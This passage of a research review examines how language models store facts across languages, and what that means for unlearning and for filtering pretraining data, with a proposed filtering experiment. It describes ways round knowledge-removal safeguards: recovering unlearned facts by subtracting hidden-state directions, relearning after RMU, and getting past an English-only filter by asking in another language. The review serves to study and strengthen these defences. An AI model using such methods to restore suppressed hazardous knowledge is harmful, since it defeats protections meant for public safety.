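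In some models, researchers can disable the language-specific parts directly. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a test that identifies experts exclusive to one language and switches them off at early, middle or late layers. The test measures accuracy on maths problems in eight languages, so it gives evidence about how a model processes a language rather than where it stores facts.

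### Layers before and after unlearning

Xiang and colleagues looked for the layers where unlearning takes effect. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the same question in English and in another language and compared the hidden states of the last token, layer by layer. Their measure was cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Even unrelated questions score high on this measure, so the researchers relied on differences between layers and between models.

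Before unlearning, the similarity between languages stayed high through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the late ones, where the model prepares its output in different languages. When the researchers told the model to answer every question in English, much of the late drop disappeared. This agrees with their finding that the model taught in English could process many German questions but couldn't produce the answers in German.

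After unlearning, the similarity between languages was almost unchanged in the early and middle layers and differed only in the late ones. Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for each question before and after unlearning. The states stayed very similar for about the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop in similarity for Chinese, and then diverged. They conclude that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns what it has retrieved into an answer.

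They also warn that similarity doesn't measure retrieval, since two states can point in the same direction without the model using the same facts. They describe their interpretation as suggestive trends rather than strong causal claims. A model that has never read about Al-Kuwaiti would probably also represent an English question about him and its German translation in similar ways, since it can understand both without knowing the answer. Intact similarity between languages after unlearning therefore shows that the model can still match questions across languages, but not that it still has the facts.

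The late change at the last token could come from either erasure or late suppression. Fierro and colleagues found that information about the subject reaches the last token mostly in the later layers. If unlearning had erased the facts that early layers retrieve at the author's name, the last token would still look normal until the layers where those facts would normally arrive. Measuring the states at the author's name as well would help to distinguish the two explanations.

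The training setup also favoured small changes. For each forgotten question, the researchers drew ten retained ones and penalised the model for changing its predictions on them. They removed only two authors at a time and acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for larger removals.

Xiang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to plot the hidden states for the forget questions in two dimensions. They compared the original, taught and unlearned models. For Chinese questions, the taught and unlearned models were clearly separate by layer 10, and all three models formed distinct clusters by the last layer. For English, the taught and unlearned models often stayed in one broad cluster, although the two states for any given question were still far apart. Some change was therefore visible well before the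 late layers, even though cosine similarity in those earlier layers remained high.

To describe these changes, the researchers split the difference that unlearning makes to question $i$ at a given layer into two parts:

$$h_i^{\text{unlearned}} - h_i^{\text{taught}} = g + \varepsilon_i.$$

The vector $g$ is a shift common to all the forget questions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part specific to question $i$. For most languages, the common shift had about the same size at every layer, while the specific part grew towards the output. In Chinese, the common shift rose sharply between about layers 8 and 18. A common shift could reflect a general tendency to refuse questions about the forgotten authors, which the training rewarded. If it moves all the languages the same way, it need not disturb the similarity between them.

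Xiang and colleagues expected successful unlearning to bring the unlearned model and the original model together, so they take the separation between them as further evidence of suppression. But the original model had not learned the retained authors, so even perfect unlearning would leave a gap. A retain-only model would show how large that gap should be.

The same study has better evidence of suppression. Without retraining the models, the researchers recovered about 50 per cent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. Apart from lucky guesses, a model can return only facts that its weights still contain.

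### Editing a single layer

If languages share the middle of the network, changing only a middle layer should remove a fact from all of them. Li and colleagues based their method, MUTE, on this idea. It applies an ordinary unlearning method to one chosen layer, with the weights of all the others frozen, using examples in three languages.

MUTE picks the layer with two measures. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the hidden states for a set of questions in one language with those for the same questions in another. In its linear form it is

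$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each row of $X$ is the hidden state for one question, with the average subtracted. $Y$ contains the states for the same questions in the other language, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high when questions that lie close together in English also lie close together in Hindi, even if the English and Hindi states point in different directions. The other measure, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), compares similarity within a language with similarity between languages. A value near zero means the states don't group by language.

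A layer qualifies if its average CKA across language pairs is at least the mean for all layers and its LRDS is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest LRDS of any layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, with $\alpha = 2.5$, this gave layers 8 to 23 of 32. For RMU, Li and colleagues used layer 9, the earliest layer where CKA peaks, so that the disruption carries through all the later layers.

The procedure leaves some room for choice. The researchers set $\alpha$ separately for each model, between 1.5 and 4.5. SLUG, another removal method, makes one large update to a single layer. Their rule is to choose the deepest qualifying layer, which would be layer 23, but they used layer 20.

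They tested MUTE on the chemistry questions described earlier. In that earlier test, RMU at layer 2 destroyed the model's knowledge of history and law in the languages left out of the removal, and RMU at layer 30 removed nothing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the removal languages (English, Spanish and Portuguese) and the others (German, French, Hindi and Italian).

| Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry, removal languages | Chemistry, other languages | History and law, removal languages | History and law, other languages |
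|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| After fine-tuning | 78 | 73 | 69 | 52 |
| RMU at layer 4 | 1 | 1 | 62 | 32 |
| RMU at layer 9 | 2 | 1 | 65 | 47 |
| RMU at layer 16 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 50 |

Editing layer 9 or 16 to remove chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese stopped the chemistry answers in all seven languages, and the model lost little history and law. Removal in German, French and Italian had about the same result. If the model stored each language's knowledge strictly separately, the German answers should have survived the first removal. Before any unlearning, though, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on all the subjects in every language tested, so most of what it lost came from that multilingual fine-tuning, not from pretraining.

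Even if the model stores a separate copy of the knowledge for each language, unlearning in one language could block answers in another if the copies depend on the same earlier layer. If the layer chosen for RMU represents chemistry in much the same way in every language, RMU will scramble the representations of German questions too, and the later layers will not receive the information they need to form an answer. A German copy in those later layers would still be there, but the model could not use it.

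Li and colleagues argue that the knowledge is gone, citing a test with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Edits at the chosen layers reduced the probability of the correct chemistry answer in English from about 29 per cent to 1.5 per cent, while the figure for history and law in Hindi barely changed, from 30.1 to 29.6 per cent. But a scrambled hidden state would give the same result even if the rest of the network still held the facts. The test shows that the answer no longer forms, which rules out a block that acts only at the output, but it can't show that the facts have been erased.

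The experiment's design gives a reason to doubt that the edits erased the facts. Editing layer 9 leaves the weights of layer 16 unchanged, and vice versa, yet either edit alone stopped the model from giving the answers. If the facts were stored in one layer, at most one edit could have erased them, and the other must have blocked access to them. Both edits could have erased facts only if each layer stored a part needed for recall.

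Li and colleagues also ran the other methods at different depths. The next table shows accuracy averaged over all seven languages, first for chemistry and then for history and law. After fine-tuning, these averages were 75 and 59.

| Method | Layer 2 or 3 | Chosen layer | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 / 22 | 1 / 55 | 74 / 59 |
| SLUG | 0 / 0 | 35 / 31 | 75 / 60 |
| SimNPO | 1 / 55 | 0 / 59 | 69 / 58 |

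The researchers report a consistent pattern across the three methods, but it holds only for the late layer, where every method failed. SimNPO worked almost as well near the start of the network as at the chosen layer. SLUG never separated chemistry from the other subjects well, and at layer 9 it wiped out both. The damage from early edits therefore seems to depend on the method. RMU is designed to distort the hidden states, while SimNPO lowers the probability of particular answers and can leave the early processing of other text unchanged.

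The other two models had so little knowledge to preserve that the test could hardly show whether one layer was better than another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit at the chosen layer, 19, left accuracy on chemistry at 16 per cent, compared with 34 per cent after a late edit, but accuracy on history and law was only 13 and 14 per cent. In BLOOM, accuracy on history and law was 6.4 per cent after the edit at the chosen layer and 6.0 per cent after an early one.

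The failure at layer 30 does not necessarily contradict Xiang and colleagues' finding that unlearning acts late, because the two studies measured different things. Xiang and colleagues let training change all the weights and observed where the hidden states differed, whereas Li and colleagues restricted which weights could change. A change to weights in the middle of the network may not affect the last token until much later layers. The late layers could also show the effects of unlearning without being able to produce it on their own.

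### Removing the shared part

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck divided the weights by direction instead of by layer. They used UNLEARN to find a small set of directions tied to the forgotten facts in each language, then separated the directions that the languages share from the remainder for each language, which they call its residual.

A t-SNE plot of the directions in Aya-23 showed substantial overlap between languages. On its own, the plot is weak evidence, because t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two and can distort the distances between points. The interventions are more informative. When the researchers removed the shared directions, forgetting passed their threshold in every language. When they removed the residual of one language, the model forgot the facts in that language, with a modest loss of general ability, and showed little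 or no forgetting in the others.

Recall in a given language seems to need both the shared directions and that language's residual. Removing the residual made the language forget even though the shared directions remained, and removing the shared directions left the residual unusable. These results fit a single record with language-specific access better than they fit either shared storage alone or a complete copy in each language.

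But the shared directions might hold only what lets the model recognise the author in any language, while the residuals hold separate copies of his biography. Removing either part would then have the same effects as in the experiment.

Lizzo and Heck also describe the harm to the model inconsistently. They write in their abstract that removing the shared part harms all languages, but report in the text that the model retained strong utility. "Harms" may refer only to the loss of the forgotten facts. If it refers to general ability, some of the apparent forgetting may have been damage, and the experiment would be much weaker evidence about where the model stores knowledge.

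The researchers also developed the method that defines which directions count as shared. Neither intervention has a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, which would show whether the effect depends on the shared part or on the amount removed. The result would be more convincing if another group found a similar division with a different method.

### One teaching language or five

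None of these internal experiments compares a model that could have separate copies of the knowledge with one that could not. Xiang and colleagues make this comparison possible because they also taught models about the authors in all five languages at once. It is a closer match than the earlier comparisons because the same researchers used the same removal method, questions and scoring for both kinds of model. If the model taught in five languages has separate copies, it should be more resistant to removal in another language.

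The table shows the average points the models lost on questions in each language after unlearning in one of the other four languages. In the columns for one teaching language, the model learned about the authors in the same language as the questions. Scores before unlearning were between 82 and 100.

| Language of the questions | Qwen, one teaching language | Qwen, five | Gemma, one teaching language | Gemma, five |
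|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 24 | 33 | 21 |
| Chinese | −3 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| German | 16 | 25 | 39 | 26 |
| Russian | 8 | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| Turkish | 29 | 25 | 43 | 30 |
| Average | 13 | 20 | 29 | 20 |

Teaching in five languages made Qwen's answers more vulnerable to removal in another language in 15 of the 20 pairings, but made Gemma's less vulnerable in 15 of 20. Gemma's results fit the prediction of separate copies, while Qwen's contradict it.

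Part of the difference probably comes from how much the removal had to change. Qwen models taught in one language could hardly answer in the others, while those taught in five answered well in all of them, so the removal had to make larger changes. Gemma transferred more between languages. Its English-taught version already scored 86 on German questions, so there was knowledge to remove in several languages whether Gemma was taught in one or five. That makes Gemma the fairer test, but the researchers ran each Gemma experiment only once, whereas they repeated the Qwen removals with five pairs of authors.

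Individual languages in Gemma also differed far more than the averages suggest. In the model taught in five languages, removal in English lowered the Turkish score by 76 points out of 82 and the German score by 70 out of 97, but the Chinese score by only 11 out of 90. The model had been trained on Turkish and German text about the authors, so strictly separate copies for each language can't explain the Turkish and German drops. The simplest reading is that English, German and Turkish depend on much the same record, or at least the same route to it, while training on Chinese text gave the model another way to reach the answer.

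## What the results mean for filtering pretraining data

Shared storage can make unlearning easier but filtering harder. If a model stores one record of a fact for both German and English, unlearning the fact in English may also remove it from German answers. But the model can learn the fact from a German document that the filter missed and state it in English. If it stores a separate copy for each language, unlearning in English would leave the German copy in place, but filtering the English text would at least keep the fact out of English answers.

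### Why failed unlearning reveals little about filtering

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the fact, so a correct answer afterward may only mean that the removal was incomplete. If the developer instead removes every document about the fact from the pretraining data, the model never learns it, and there is nothing to suppress or for an attacker to recover.

Xiang and colleagues' method for recovering forgotten answers depends on this difference. They trained the taught model to forget other authors, whom it was supposed to remember, and measured how its hidden states changed on English questions about them. This gave a direction for each layer that reflects forgetting in general rather than any particular author. They then subtracted these directions from the hidden states of the original unlearned model while it answered questions. Although the directions came only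 from English questions, subtracting them also restored some answers in the other four languages. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. The researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten authors, so the half of the lost knowledge that came back in Qwen2.5-7B is close to the most the method could recover. The same correction could at most make a model that had never read about the authors more willing to guess.

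Three studies have compared filtering with unlearning by trying to teach the model the missing subject afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of a pretraining corpus. They compared this with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the hidden states that harmful text produces. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

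The size of the advantage depends on the filtering method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. A model whose training text had the medical words cut out needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to regain its ability as an unfiltered model that had gone through RMU. A model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia. After RMU, the model relearned biology from 13 million tokens, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered text.

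Facts that a filter removes from the pretraining data are usually harder to recover than facts that unlearning suppresses. This doesn't settle what happens when the filter removes a fact in one language but misses it in another.

Successful unlearning also doesn't show whether filtering only some languages would be enough. Li and colleagues stopped a model from answering chemistry questions in seven languages by editing a single middle layer, but a filter only changes the training data. If a developer removed chemistry only from the English, Spanish and Portuguese text, the model would still learn it from the German text.

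### What teaching in one language shows

The teaching step of these experiments is more relevant to filtering than the removal step, because a model taught a fact only in German resembles one whose developer perfectly filtered the fact out of every other language. Lu and Koehn based their false-news experiment on this resemblance.

Xiang and colleagues' scores before any unlearning show what an English-speaking user could get out of such a model. The third column of figures is the score in the second column plus the gain from telling the model to answer in the language it was taught in. The English-taught model scored 93 on English questions.

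| Only language with text on the fact | Asked there, answered there | Asked in English, answered in English | Asked in English, answered in the teaching language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82 | 8 | 19 |
| German | 90 | 16 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 12 | 32 |
| Turkish | 99 | 11 | 44 |

When users ask in English and want English answers, the models score only 8 to 16 points, and much of that may be guesswork. This suggests that a perfect English filter would protect most English conversations, but users could easily get around it. The German-taught model scores 49 on English questions if the user asks for German answers, which any translation tool can turn into English. Asking in German raises the score to 90.

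All three accounts of storage predict the 90, since a model that has read German text about a subject can answer German questions about it. A determined user can get around an English-only filter by translating the question, so it matters little where the model stores the fact. Storage location matters more for accidental disclosure, such as an English reply that reveals someone's address from a Turkish web page.

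Fine-tuning on invented authors may understate how far knowledge of a real subject would spread between languages. Claims spread further in Lu and Koehn's models, which were also trained on true English articles about the same events. Real corpora are more like this, because a filter for dangerous virology leaves ordinary biology in place. A German article that slips through adds to a subject that the training data already covers well in English. Leaks from some languages may spread less, though, since claims planted in Hausa rarely spread to other languages.

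The closest evidence from pretraining is the Persian experiment, in which a little under two-fifths of the model's improvement survived the removal of every Persian sentence about the subject. This shows that knowledge can get past a filter in one language, but here it passed from the dominant language into a smaller one. That is the less worrying direction, because developers are more likely to have a good English filter and poor ones elsewhere. The large gains on English questions in Skow and colleagues' models suggest that what a model learns from text in other languages may be especially likely to carry over into English.

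### A toy calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the missed documents could matter. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 English documents on a forbidden subject and 2,000 in other languages. The filter misses 5 per cent of the English ones, which is 500 documents, and 80 per cent of the others, which is 1,600. All of these numbers are invented for illustration. The amount of text that informs the model's English answers, counted in English documents, is then

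$$E = 500 + 1{,}600\,w,$$

where $w$ is the worth of a document in another language relative to an English one.

If the model stores strictly separate copies for each language, $w$ is zero. If storage is shared or partly shared, Skow and colleagues' averages give two rough values for $w$. When both question and answer were in another language, the gain was 0.09, compared with 0.82 in the teaching language, a ratio of 0.11. When only the question was in another language, the gain was 0.47, a ratio of 0.57.

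| Assumption | $w$ | Contribution of other languages | English equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| English question, English answer | 0.11 | 176 | 676 |
| English question, answer in the document's language | 0.57 | 912 | 1,412 |

Under the last assumption, text in other languages supplies nearly two-thirds of what the model can use, though it made up only a sixth of the original documents. The choice of weight also affects where a developer should focus. Halving the English misses catches 250 more documents. Halving the misses in other languages catches 800 more, which are worth 88 English documents at the lower weight and 456 at the higher. The two improvements are equally useful at a weight of about 0.31.

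Neither weight was measured in pretraining. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned models of three to four billion parameters, mostly on invented facts, after the models had already learned their languages. The weights also differ by model. When both question and answer are in another language, the weight is 0.04 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.16 for Tiny Aya, which would put the total between about 560 and 760 documents. Many of the languages behind these averages are low-resource, so the lower weight may be too low for English. The higher weight is probably too high, because the start of the correct answer can help the model produce the rest.

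The calculation also assumes a linear effect, with every document adding the same amount of knowledge. The first documents probably matter most, because recall in Liu and colleagues' study followed the logarithm of the document count. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, cutting 10,000 documents to 500 is a reduction of 1.30. The missed documents in other languages would add back 0.13 at the lower weight and 0.45 at the higher, undoing about a tenth or a third of the reduction, which is less alarming than the linear figures.

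But the same logarithm makes those documents more important when the English filter is nearly perfect. If the filter missed nothing, the 1,600 documents in other languages would still count as 176 English ones at the lower weight. That is above 108, the threshold that best predicted OLMo-7B's recall in English. If all the documents stated the same fact, the model would probably learn it from the other languages alone, and improving the English filter would not prevent that.

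### What filtering studies have tested

Published work on pretraining filters has concentrated on English. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM, an English-language web corpus. Their filter began with a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 biology papers. In the first 500 billion tokens, they deleted any document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents. The last 50 billion tokens included more scientific text. For these, one version of the filter again used only the list, and another sent the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which let some through.

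The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP questions about biological threats, where guessing would score 25. The researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The last column gives the average score on four tests of unrelated abilities.

| Filter | Four options shown | Options scored separately | Unrelated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
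| Blocklist throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, then classifier at the end | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models performed close to chance when they had to score each answer without seeing the others, and filtering used under 1 per cent of the training compute. For a multilingual corpus, the filter's weak point is its first stage, the blocklist. It caught 98 per cent of the targeted text in English test documents, but any document with fewer than two listed terms went into the corpus without further checks. A Russian article on virology would often contain none of the terms. Some, such as "t4 dna ligase" and the names of virus strains, look much the same in German or Spanish, so the filter would probably catch more in those languages than in Russian or Hindi. O'Brien and colleagues say that web text is hard to curate partly because it is multilingual, but their experiments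 used an English corpus and English benchmarks, so they couldn't measure how this affects filtering.

There is also little public information about commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had said they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

Rathi and Radford's filter removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier marks medical words and phrases, the researchers replace them with a placeholder, and the model trains on the rest. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English educational web pages. For the largest model, token filtering caused a compute slowdown of about 7,000, meaning an unfiltered model needs about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text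 equally well. Removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss outside biology.

The reason for filtering tokens rather than whole documents applies to languages too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, could produce some basic French because a few of those documents contained short French quotations. A nominally English corpus may therefore contain enough text in another language to teach a model something, in passages too short for a document filter to detect.

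Building a good token classifier for Hindi could be much harder than for English. Rathi and Radford got their best results from a classifier whose underlying model they had trained on the same kind of web text as the corpus, with half of its training text taken from medical papers. It scored 0.894, against 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model, on a measure that combines missed and wrongly flagged tokens, where 1 is perfect. Many languages don't have enough medical papers to train a classifier this way. Even a few errors matter, because when the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, the first few errors weakened the filter more than later ones did.

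They found two partial remedies that might help with weaker languages. One is to lower the threshold so that the filter removes anything that might be medical. This worked even with a poor classifier, as long as the model being pretrained was large enough to learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. In a low-resource language, though, an aggressive filter may leave too little text. The other is to train a token classifier on labels from a much weaker model. The token classifier outperformed its teacher, but a document classifier trained the same way did not. The teacher in that test was a small English model, and a teacher that handles Hindi poorly may make errors too systematic for a student to correct.

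Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish itself as the knowledge to remove, so they did not test whether facts pass between languages. The model was bad at Spanish when they filtered out all the Spanish stories, but its Spanish improved quickly when they let even a few through. This supports the view that the first missed documents matter most, although learning a language from a few stories is different from learning a fact.

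Their own method keeps the text but reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 units in each layer's feed-forward block. Text that a classifier has labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved part, which the researchers set to zero after training. Unlabelled text can change the whole network, but unlabelled Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved part. The method therefore worked better than filtering when the classifier missed documents, though the model's English was somewhat worse.

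This could be useful for a multilingual corpus. If a developer labelled only the English documents on a subject, and the model processed German documents on it through the same reserved units, zeroing those units would remove much of what the model had learned from both. The result would depend on how much the languages share storage. Shilov and colleagues' larger experiment can't show whether this works, because it used biology in English Wikipedia.

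In two later papers, filters behaved differently by language, but both papers concern fine-tuning data that might weaken a model's safety training, not facts in a pretraining corpus. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a filter applied to WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, removed English conversations 1.46 times as often as those in other languages. It removed conversations in each of the other major languages at only 0.26 to 0.65 times the baseline rate. The English conversations may have been more harmful, but the paper notes that other researchers have often found non-English fine-tuning data to weaken safety, so the filter may have missed harmful text in those languages.

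*Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) suggests one way that could happen. Its filter evaluates each training example using the hidden states the example produces, and the most useful layers only partly overlapped between languages. Using both the shared and the language-specific layers reduced harmful replies after fine-tuning. According to the paper, the filter may still be biased against low-resource languages, because it depends on how the model refuses requests in each language and on the examples available.

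### An experiment with matched models

None of these studies compares a model filtered in one language with a model filtered in all of them. Researchers could pretrain four models on the same multilingual corpus, removing a harmless subject, such as astronomy, from only the English text for one model, only the other languages for another, every language for the third, and none for the fourth. They should replace each deleted document with one on another subject in the same language, so that the models differ only in the astronomy text they are trained on. They should also label documents in every language as thoroughly as their budget allows, because a filter that misses more Hindi than English would leave astronomy text in Hindi even when they meant to remove it from every language.

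Each model would answer questions asked in every language, with the answer language varied separately. The expected results for the two partly filtered models depend on which account of storage is correct.

| Astronomy filtered from | Separate copies | Shared storage | Mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English answers as poor as in the fully filtered model | English answers clearly better than in the fully filtered model | English questions work if the model answers in another language, and English answers are poor |
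| Other languages only | Answers in those languages as poor as in the fully filtered model | Answers in those languages nearly as good as in the unfiltered model | Questions in those languages work if the model answers in English |

The share of English knowledge that comes from other languages would be

$$T = \frac{s_{\text{English filtered}} - s_{\text{all filtered}}}{s_{\text{none filtered}} - s_{\text{all filtered}}},$$

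where $s$ is each model's score on English questions. If the unfiltered model scored 70 per cent, the fully filtered one 25 and the one filtered only in English 43, $T$ would be 0.4. This is residual access with the fully filtered model in place of the retain-only model.

A low $T$ would still be ambiguous, because filtering English removes most of the documents on the subject, and even a model with one shared record might do badly after training on so few. A fifth model would separate the two explanations. If the corpus had 10,000 astronomy documents in English and 2,000 in other languages, the English-only filter would leave the 2,000. For the fifth model, the researchers would instead delete 10,000 at random from all 12,000, leaving about 1,667 in English and 333 in other languages. If documents in every language contribute equally to one shared record, the two models should answer English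 questions about equally well. If each language has its own copy, the fifth should do much better.

The models need not be huge, but very small ones won't work. Rathi and Radford switched to educational pages because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical benchmarks when trained on ordinary web text. A multilingual corpus spreads the same training over more languages, so the models would probably have to be larger. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 GPU-hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model, or five days on 128 processors, and their contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. A well-funded academic group or a government institute could afford five such models.

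The same models would also provide a better standard for unlearning. If the forget set is the English documents on astronomy, the ideal result is the model filtered only in English, including what it learned from German and Hindi text. Researchers could unlearn astronomy in English from the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered model. Astronomy facts found only in the unlearned model would be ones the method failed to remove, while facts found in both would have come from the other languages.
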